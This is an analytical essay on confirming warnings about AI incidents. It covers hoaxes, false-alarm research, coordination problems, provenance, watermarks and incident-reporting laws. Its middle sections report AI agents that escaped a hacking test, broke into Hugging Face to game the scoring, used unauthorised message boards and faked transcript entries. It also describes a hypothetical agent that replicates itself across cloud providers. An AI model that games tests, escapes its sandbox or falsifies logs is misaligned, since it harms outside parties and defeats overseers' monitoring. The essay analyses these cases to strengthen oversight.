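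Needless responses can also do more harm as hoaxes accumulate. A crew inspecting an intact bridge can't attend to a broken one, so the tenth hoax of the night may do far more harm than the first. Some needless responses are dangerous in themselves. During the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, which killed nearly 500 people, false rumours spread on WhatsApp that a dam was about to burst. According to AIDR's *Emergency agency communicators are our bulwark against this current threat*, an opinion article for Australian emergency managers, rescue operations halted and families trying to flee the imaginary flood clogged the roads. False reports of closed roads, which like the dam rumours did not require AI, also held up rescuers.

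Different responses to the same warning can have different thresholds. Holding trains for 90 minutes costs far less than closing the line for a week. If the week-long closure cost 100 times as much as the hold, and the loss from a collapse were still 1,000 times the cost of the hold, the threshold for the longer closure would be about 9%. It makes sense to take the cheaper step on weak evidence and use the time to look for better evidence before taking the more expensive one, much as Hendy described.

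Anyone who knows that an operator has a low threshold for stopping trains can stop them with a single fake picture. The operator can't safely become more sceptical, but it can make hoaxes less disruptive. If a camera let staff check a bridge's condition in five minutes, a fake picture of damage would delay very few trains.

A warning about an AI system may be harder to act on than one about a bridge, because switching off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could do serious damage, even if it were only for a day. If ignoring a true warning would do only twice as much harm as a needless shutdown, a shutdown would be justified only if the warning was more than about 33% likely to be true. A dispute over whether somebody had forged the logs could then easily decide whether anyone acted.

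### Fifteen crises and a fake police briefing

One inspection could settle the Lancaster hoax, but after a terrorist attack or during a riot, many false claims may circulate at once, and there may be nowhere to send an inspector. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald studied such crises in *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Horton (2026) writes in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that they reviewed earlier research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident involving AI.

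The researchers identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to create or spread harmful material. The first was the murder of three girls in Southport, England, which led to days of anti-Muslim riots. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that an AI-driven news site called Channel3Now was the first to publish false information about the suspect, and that AI-generated songs urged people to "hunt down" groups they associated with him. After a driver hit crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts.

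During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, both sides circulated AI-generated videos that seemed to show missile strikes on particular cities. Stockwell thinks the videos may have made it harder for frightened civilians to work out where they would be safe.

The study is good evidence that AI-made material now often appears during crises, but it doesn't establish how much difference the material made. The researchers selected crises in which AI had played a part, so we can't use the count of 15 to estimate what share of all crises were affected. They also couldn't observe how the Southport riots would have unfolded without AI. A parliamentary inquiry said the lack of facts about the suspect had created a "vacuum" in which misinformation could grow, and ordinary rumours could have filled it. CETaS studied elections separately, and Stockwell told the news agency Newseria that there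 was no evidence AI had directly influenced results, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

The study was also mostly about people believing false material, but it includes one case of the opposite error, in which Grok rejected genuine Metropolitan Police footage. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that Grok's claim got two million views. However, the footage showed a protest, so it was not a warning that anyone had to act on.

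The last crisis on the list was the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, when two gunmen opened fire on a Jewish event and killed at least 15 people. A video then appeared in which Krissy Barrett, the head of the Australian Federal Police, seemed to announce that officers had arrested four Indian nationals over the attack. Some posts claimed that the four were Hindu extremists pretending to be Muslims. *AI used to put words into the mouth of police chief* (Elmas, 2025) reports that fact-checkers at the Australian news agency AAP established that she had made no such announcement.

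*Guardian Australia* had published a clip of a real press conference Barrett gave on 18 December. Somebody had replaced her words with what seemed to be AI-generated speech, altered her mouth to match, and kept the newspaper's watermark. Her head movements were almost identical in the two versions, but the official transcript contained nothing about Indian nationals. A second fake used the same method. According to AAP's *Manipulated video spreads confusion about Bondi Beach gunmen*, it put a new voice over television footage of the New South Wales premier so that he seemed to reveal the gunmen's nationality.

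Both fakes were easy to expose because the originals were public. A fake of a press conference that never took place would have no original, so the police would have to deny it themselves. AAP published its check of the Barrett video on 23 December, five days after the real press conference. That was quick enough to correct the record, but people would need to know much sooner whether an evacuation order was real.

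These videos are more worrying for emergency response than a fake picture of a bridge. People who doubt a picture look to the police or the railway to confirm it, but these forgers imitated the kind of authority people rely on for confirmation. If many people learn that police briefings can be faked, they may hesitate to act on a real one. A safe response then depends partly on how people react to a warning after several false ones.

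### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore real ones

In the fable, villagers ignore the boy who cried wolf because he has lied to them before. Researchers can test this idea with tornado warnings in the United States, because about three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the place and period the warning covers. The share of false alarms, called the *false alarm ratio*, varies by county.

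In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared the false-alarm ratio with deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms caused about as many deaths as earlier warnings prevented, so forecasters could not reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms.

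Death counts don't depend on memory, but they don't show how people responded to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people by telephone about their responses, within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. For every increase of ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a person took any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%.

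Trainor and colleagues rightly urged significant caution about this result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. Of those who did, 65% rated false alarms as rare (one or two on a ten-point scale), although more than half the warnings in most of their areas were false. These ratings also did not predict whether people acted. It is hard to see how false alarms that people don't notice could make them complacent, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the effect.

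*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of the three studies, found no such effect. It used a 2016 survey of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. The estimates leaned slightly towards more action in counties with more false alarms, and they are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in the telephone study. The odds that a person had acted rose by about 1% for each percentage point increase in the share of warnings they *believed* were false alarms.

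Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react after a false alarm. Of the respondents, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, 38% expected to second-guess it, and 55% expected to look for more information before deciding what to do. Most people seem to forgive a forecaster who was wrong for a good reason. But these answers were predictions, and respondents' accounts of what they had actually done could concern events from long before the survey.

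Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may weaken people's response to real ones, but they give little support to the idea that people stop listening altogether. The risk is still large enough to count. If each false alarm makes people slightly less likely to act on the next real one, C, the cost of a needless response, should include that future loss, and the threshold should be somewhat higher than the one the rule gives when applied to each warning separately.

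Some people stop responding to alarms after false ones. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and find out whether an alarm was real, even though "waiting is probably not the right decision". Another got into his truck and drove to the evacuation site every time the siren sounded.

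No published study appears to show people ignoring a real emergency alert because they thought it was AI-generated. The experiments on deepfake warnings mostly used politicians' speeches and news items, and people have more reason to trust an alert that the government's own system sends to every phone in a town than a video on a feed. The tornado studies are only a partial substitute, because their false alarms were honest mistakes by one official source. People might blame a hoaxer for a forged alert and still trust the weather service, or they might find deliberate deception harder to forgive than a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning without just cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to.

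This gap in the evidence matters for a popular proposal. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recommends that emergency managers show the public examples of common fakes, including fabricated official warnings, before each hurricane or wildfire season. This is a form of inoculation, so it may also make people more suspicious of genuine warnings. A campaign about fake evacuation orders could cause deaths if it made a few people hesitate over a real one, so somebody should first test how it affects people's response to genuine alerts.

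### Why acting together is harder

Network Rail could stop the trains by itself, but several organisations have to act together to deal with many other dangers. Each then has to judge whether the warning is true and what the others will do.

Suppose two organisations receive the same warning. Acting costs each of them 1 and brings a benefit of 5, but only if the threat is real and the other organisation acts too. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the threat is real. If q is the chance that the other would act on a real threat, the expected gain from acting is

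0.6 × q × 5 − 1 = 3q − 1

An organisation that thinks the other has a 60% chance of acting expects to gain 0.8, so it acts. At 30%, it expects to lose 0.1, so it does nothing, even though its opinion of the evidence is the same. If it could deal with the threat alone, it would expect to gain 2, and it would act on any warning with more than a 20% chance of being true.

Two equally well-informed pairs of organisations can therefore behave in opposite ways. Each organisation is right to do what it expects the other in its pair to do, so both act if they expect each other to act, and neither acts if they expect each other to hold back.

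Synthetic media can hinder an emergency response even when it fools nobody. For example, an AI developer may have the original logs of an incident and be certain that the danger is real, while the cloud provider whose computers run the AI has seen only copies. If the developer thinks the provider will probably dismiss the copies as forgeries, and puts the chance that it will act at 15%, the developer expects to lose 0.25 by acting alone. It therefore holds back, even though the provider may have believed the copies.

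### Common knowledge and public announcements

The two organisations lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a thought experiment, the electronic mail game, to show how much can depend on these further levels of knowledge.

This example raises the game's cost of acting from 1 to 3, so two organisations that act together against a real threat gain 2 each, and one that acts alone loses 3. Even an organisation that is certain of the threat will now act only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to act. Threats are rare, so an organisation that hears nothing does nothing. When the developer detects a threat, its computer automatically emails the provider. The provider's computer automatically confirms receipt, the developer's computer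 confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost.

Suppose the developer's first email gets no answer. Either the email or the confirmation went missing. The email is slightly more likely to be the one that went missing, because a confirmation can go missing only if the email arrived. If the email went missing, the provider knows nothing and will not act. The developer therefore gives the provider less than a 50% chance of acting, and does nothing.

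Suppose the first email arrived, but the provider got no answer to its confirmation. Either the confirmation was lost, in which case the developer is doing nothing for the reason just given, or the developer's next email was lost. The first possibility is again slightly more likely, so the provider does nothing either. The same reasoning applies however many emails arrive. Both organisations have known about the threat since the first email arrived, but if they are perfectly logical, neither ever acts on it.

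Real people don't reason through a hundred steps, and Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that players would still hold back after many messages. But private messages can leave people much less sure of one another than of the facts, especially when they would lose a lot by acting alone.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies solve this problem because people at a coronation or a mass meeting see both the event and everyone else watching it. He found a similar effect in American television advertising. Companies selling products that are more attractive when other people use them, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and pay more per viewer. Someone watching the Super Bowl knows that millions of others have just seen the same advertisement.

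A public confirmation can therefore change what people do even if it tells them nothing new about the danger. In the earlier example, where acting costs 1, suppose a government official phones each organisation separately and convinces it that the chance of a real threat is 90%. If neither knows about the other's call and each gives the other a 20% chance of acting, each still expects to lose 0.1 by acting, so both hold back. Now suppose the official instead puts both on the same call and adds no evidence, so the chance of a real threat stays at 60%. If hearing each other agree to act raises the chance each gives the other of acting (q) to 60%, both expect to gain by acting, so both act.

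Forged briefings like the Barrett video threaten this use of public statements. A viewer who correctly recognises a genuine police announcement may still wonder whether the neighbours will think it is fake. Chatbots can also weaken common knowledge, even when their answers are correct, because each user gets a private answer and doesn't know what the others were told. People need to be able to confirm an announcement and to expect that others can confirm it too.

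Common knowledge can do harm when the thing everyone has heard is false. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* describes a banking panic that experts imagined at workshops held by CETaS and the think tank Demos. Customers cannot see their bank records, the helplines are down and deepfaked reports are spreading. By the end of the day, the financial system is close to collapse. In a bank run, a customer who knows that a report is fake may still have good reason to withdraw money, because a bank can fail if enough other customers believe the report. Showing each customer privately that the report is false would not be enough to stop the run, because customers also need to know that the others have seen the correction.

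### Containing an AI incident together

Some AI incidents would need this kind of joint action. Suppose an AI agent has used stolen passwords to rent computers from several cloud providers and is running copies of itself on them. The developer can block the agent from the developer's own servers, but that does not stop the copies. One cloud provider can shut down the machines it controls, cutting off some innocent customers by mistake, but the agent keeps running elsewhere. A government may be able to order companies in its own country to act, but not companies abroad.

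Each additional partner an organisation depends on lowers its expected gain from acting. In the example where acting reduces an organisation's payoff by 1 and the chance of a real threat is 60%, an organisation that depends on one partner with a 60% chance of acting expects to gain 0.8. If it depends on two such partners who decide independently, the chance that both act is 36%, and the expected gain falls to 0.08. With three partners, it expects to lose about 0.35. So four organisations could all do nothing even if each thinks that the warning is probably true and that each of the others will probably respond.

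The example is harsher than many real cases because it assumes that partial action achieves nothing. If shutting down half the copies prevented half the damage, each provider would have a reason to act alone. The partners' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, since they would probably see some of the same evidence. Shared evidence helps if it convinces everyone, but a single accusation that it was forged could make them all hesitate.

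An opponent could prevent a joint response by making each organisation unsure whether the others believed the warning, without persuading anyone that it was fake. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned that AI was being used to "accelerate conflict and drive mistrust" and urged countries, businesses and individuals to prepare, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026).

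Researchers have studied this vulnerability under the name *epistemic security*. In a 2020 report on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that a society needs reliable information to coordinate its response to a crisis such as a pandemic. They looked at the whole process of producing, sharing, assessing and using information. Lies can disrupt that process, but so can honest mistakes, a shortage of attention, closed groups that hear only their own views, and difficulty working out whom to trust. On this view, a society with excellent scientists and accurate warnings can still fail to act in time.

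Demos defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Demos and CETaS used invented crises to look for weak points, and Demos warns that problems with a society's supply of information can slow crisis response and add to public distrust. Such scenarios can show how a failure might happen, but not how often failures occur.

As the coordination example shows, a damaged supply of information can reduce people's confidence that a warning is true and their confidence that others will treat it as true. Better detection software would mainly help with the first problem. Confidence in how others will respond depends more on whether organisations have agreed in advance whose confirmation they will all accept and what each will do when it comes.

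Such agreements are scarce. Full Fact (2026) found that Britain has no clear system for resolving uncertain information at high-pressure moments in its democracy, and no single institution responsible for keeping reliable information visible. CETaS wanted the government to set severity thresholds for deciding when false AI-made material during a crisis needs a stronger response, and to arrange data-sharing with AI companies beforehand. Internationally, Chatham House (2026) judges coordination on AI to be close to impossible under present political and economic conditions. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to use the aftermath to get governments to cooperate. This judgment may be realistic about treaties, but the companies would need at least a basic agreement before the crisis to contain it.

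Officials have begun to rehearse their response to AI incidents. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose country faced a wave of cyberattacks after criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model.

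Exercises like these can reveal unclear responsibilities and introduce people who may later need to trust one another's phone calls. But officials who sit together and work from the same scenario have common knowledge of the crisis from the start, which the developer, the cloud providers and the governments would lack in a real one. An organiser could test how teams cope without it by putting them in separate rooms, giving each a different part of the evidence, forging some of it, and timing how long they take to agree to act.

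## How a warning can be confirmed without judging how it looks

Officials who receive partly forged evidence in such an exercise could search each item for flaws, which gets harder as generators improve. They could also ask where each item came from and who else has a record of the same event. The answers don't depend on how convincing the item looks.

### Signed records inside files

*Provenance data* is a signed record attached to a file that lists who or what made the file and any later edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

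Suppose a bystander uses a phone that supports the standard to photograph a delivery robot that has just hit somebody. The phone calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that identifies the file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one. The phone puts the hash into a record with other details, such as the type of device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms that the key belongs to a phone from a particular manufacturer.

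Anyone who receives the picture can check it with free software. The program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It tests the signature with the public key that matches the phone's secret one. It then checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list and that nobody has revoked it. If someone has painted another company's logo onto the robot, the hashes won't match. An editing program that follows the standard can crop the picture and add a second signed record that refers to the first.

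A picture that passes these checks is the exact file that the key holder signed, but the scene it shows may still be false. In September 2025 a camera user, Adam Horshack, misused the multiple-exposure function of a Nikon Z6III to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. Even a camera without such a fault will sign a photograph of a fake image displayed on a good screen, and a genuine signed picture of a safety test can circulate with a caption calling it an accident.

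Provenance data is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many social networks and messaging apps discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers in any way that the video was not real. WITNESS asked California's lawmakers in August 2026 to make sure that such disclosures stay linked to a file after cropping, resizing or conversion, where technically feasible, according to the group's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*.

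Some people remove the record on purpose. An employee who photographs a document may not want the file to show which phone took the picture and when. In October 2026 WITNESS and another group, Digital Medusa, urged the European Commission not to use the standard to manage copyright, partly because of the risks to privacy and anonymity.

For now, a missing camera record is almost no evidence that a picture is forged. If a picture has a 50% chance of being genuine before anyone checks for a record, and 5% of genuine pictures reach the viewer with a valid record while no fakes do, a missing record lowers that chance to only 49%. If 90% of genuine pictures arrived with a valid record, a missing one would lower the chance to 9%. Wider use of camera records would therefore help most witnesses, but it would make people more suspicious of anyone with an old phone or a good reason to stay anonymous.

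### Watermarks in pictures and text

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. Google's SynthID, which helped expose the forged Uber badge, uses one neural network to add an invisible pattern to an image's pixels and another to detect it. Google designed the pattern to survive cropping and compression, but heavy editing can still destroy it.

SynthID's version for text marks a passage through its choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. SynthID uses a secret key and the last few words to give each candidate a score that looks random, and then favours candidates with high scores, which readers don't notice. Someone with the key can calculate the scores again and check whether their average is higher than chance would explain. This needs a fairly long passage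 and some freedom in the wording, so a short factual answer carries little or no signal. Translating or thoroughly rewriting the passage removes the signal.

A watermark shows that a particular company's AI tool probably made or altered the item, but not that the story behind it is false. Someone who uses an AI editor to sharpen a genuine photograph of an accident may add a watermark without knowing it, and an accused company could deliberately add one to a genuine picture in the same way and circulate the marked copy. A missing watermark doesn't prove that an item is genuine, because other generators may use a different mark or none.

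A person warning about an AI incident sometimes wants to prove that an AI wrote something. If a user reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a watermark in the text would support the report, and it would survive a screenshot because it is encoded in the choice of words. However, the accused company holds the key needed to detect the watermark, and the user might have told the chatbot what to write.

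A link can be a simpler way to confirm a warning. ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation on OpenAI's own website, where they can't change the chatbot's words. That rules out a chat log typed in a text editor. But the page leaves out the user's custom instructions, which could have told the chatbot to behave badly.

### Who has to mark what

By 2026 the makers of many popular AI tools were marking their output. OpenAI and Adobe attach provenance data to images, and Google said in November 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photos taken with its camera app, and Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can sign pictures. Most phones in use are older or don't do this by default, so most genuine pictures still have no signature.

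The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. This duty applies to systems launched on or after 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Since 2 August, businesses that publish deepfakes have also had to disclose that the material is artificial. Commenting on draft rules in March, WITNESS recommended combining signed records with invisible watermarks, so that one may survive if the other is lost.

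These duties will probably catch careless forgers who use well-known tools, but a determined forger can run an open-source model and leave out the mark. The Act also doesn't require cameras to sign genuine footage, so it helps a true warning only indirectly, by making unmarked material somewhat less likely to be fake.

### How four parties confirmed the Hugging Face break-in

Separate records from several organisations, rather than any of these marks, convinced people that one of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 had happened.

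On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, had hired outside forensic specialists and had told law enforcement. It also admitted that it didn't know which AI model was responsible.

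Companies rarely gain from announcing that they were hacked, so the break-in itself was easy to believe. The claim that AI had carried it out from start to finish was harder to check from outside. Hugging Face also had some stake in how it told the story, because it hosts open models. It wrote that it had to use one to analyse the attack because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work.

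On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat.

OpenAI's account was much stronger confirmation than any number of news stories about the first post. OpenAI had its own records, and its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. Hugging Face had published its account before it knew who was responsible, so it could not have shaped it to match OpenAI's. OpenAI also had to admit that it had lost control of a test and harmed another company. The admission did advertise how capable its models were, but OpenAI could have done that in less damaging ways.

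Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, also pointed to a paper that supported part of the story. In the paper, dated 11 May, researchers at several universities described the test, ExploitGym. Because the paper predates the events of July, nobody could have written it to fit them.

From then on, the two companies worked together, so their later statements were less independent. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account at the end of July, with contributions from OpenAI. It contained far more detail than the first post, but it can't count as separate confirmation of OpenAI's version. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and promised to tell the owners, who could then search their own records. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check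 its understanding of what the models had done.

### What the outside investigators could and couldn't check

OpenAI also invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

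The investigators drew their own conclusion about why OpenAI's models broke in. OpenAI had written in July that the models did it to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. To check how complete the evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not reveal anything missing from both.

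OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could say whether they thought anything important was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. These concerns affected some of their wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

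The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves because many were millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One investigator jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026). The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the agents had lied.

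By the end of August there was little reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but no outsider had confirmed how the behaviour began or checked whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period they were examining. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to test the fixes, which could take weeks or months. METR could only ask OpenAI for evidence, whereas air accident investigators can demand it from an airline.

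### What signed logs could add

Better logs would have removed some of the remaining doubts. OpenAI's copy of the message board dated from 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but they couldn't rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover all of them in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times.

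A developer can keep a log in which later changes are detectable. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the hashes stop matching if anyone deletes or rewrites an old entry. Every few minutes, the developer signs the latest hash and sends it to an outside organisation, which records the time. The organisation stores only a short string of characters and learns nothing about the log's contents. If a dispute arises months later, the developer releases the log, and others can check it against the recorded hashes to confirm that it hasn't changed. Agents that took over the developer's computers could still destroy the log, but they couldn't rewrite it undetected.

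Developers could also sign each answer a chatbot gives and let the user keep the signed copy. The user could then prove what the chatbot wrote, even if the developer had deleted its log.

A signed record can still be false, because a signature only shows who vouches for it. The agents in the July incident learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a signed log would have preserved every one. A dishonest company could also sign an invented log or leave out the worst events. It would then have signed a specific lie that a leaked file or the victim's records could expose, and it could no longer blame a forger.

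### A warning whose evidence was secret

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, even if it is perfectly signed. In December 2026, governments and AI companies warned that some of the cryptography protecting the internet was weaker than people had thought. Publishing the proof could have shown criminals how to exploit the weakness.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't affect systems in use, so the company could publish the details. Cryptographers could check the HAWK attack themselves by running it against a weakened version of HAWK for a few hours and seeing whether it worked.

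By late November there were rumours of a more serious discovery. On 2 December three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

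The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

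Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

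The statements from these two companies and two governments are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The word "valid" suggests that British experts had examined it, but Whitehouse did not explain what they had checked. If the two companies found the weaknesses independently, their agreement would be strong corroboration, but the public has only their word that they did.

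The organisations' actions are better evidence than their statements. Replacing cryptography early is expensive, and both companies had brought forward their own deadlines, which had been several years away. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately, but Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Readers could reasonably conclude that the problem was real, but they had little idea how urgent it was.

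People filled the gap with guesses. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several from well-informed people. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one widely used method was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense.

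Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. This would make a forgery unusually hard to refute. If somebody circulated an invented memo naming an algorithm, the experts who knew it was wrong would not be free to explain why. The official reassurance also had little lasting effect on the price of Bitcoin, which relies on a kind of cryptography that might be affected. On 5 December the price rose by about 3% within three minutes of the companies' statement, but by mid-afternoon it had lost the gain and was more than 25% below its level on the day before the government's warning.

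Cryptographers can prove part of a secret claim in two ways that the companies' statement did not use. The companies could have solved a public challenge, such as recovering a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to find. That would show that an attack works without explaining how, but it would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it is possible only if the attack is already practical. They could also have published a hash of their unpublished papers. Once they released the papers, anyone could use the hash to confirm that they had written them by December 2026. Until then, the hash would prove nothing about the mathematics.

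### What companies must report

The companies chose to tell the government about these weaknesses, but the law now requires reports of some other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

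| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act: most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers; the public may also report | The model's provider | The system's provider |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened |
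| What | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents" | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |
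| When it applies | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In practice from December 2027, after the Digital Omnibus |

California's short list of incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a developer loses control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

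Many disputed incidents fall outside these definitions. The false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it under either law. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. Nobody was hurt, but some agents tried to fake their own transcripts during a hacking test that was not meant to provoke deception. Whether that meets California's definition depends on how much it raised the risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. The voluntary European code is clearer, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

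A mandatory report is more believable than a press release because a company can face penalties for lying to the authorities. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. The report also records the company's early account of the incident, which it can't easily change later.

But the public never sees most of this information. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its summaries will leave out the names. If a disputed screenshot of an AI incident spreads, neither law requires the authority to say whether the company has reported a similar incident. A short public notice that a report exists, with the date and the name of the system, would give journalists something to check without exposing trade secrets or personal data.

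### Channels for people inside companies

Employees can warn about incidents that their company doesn't report. The delivery-app hoax showed that journalists can no longer rely on a badge or an internal document to verify a warning. An official channel can ask for proof that the person would never dare to publish, such as their real name and employment contract, and then investigate without revealing who they are.

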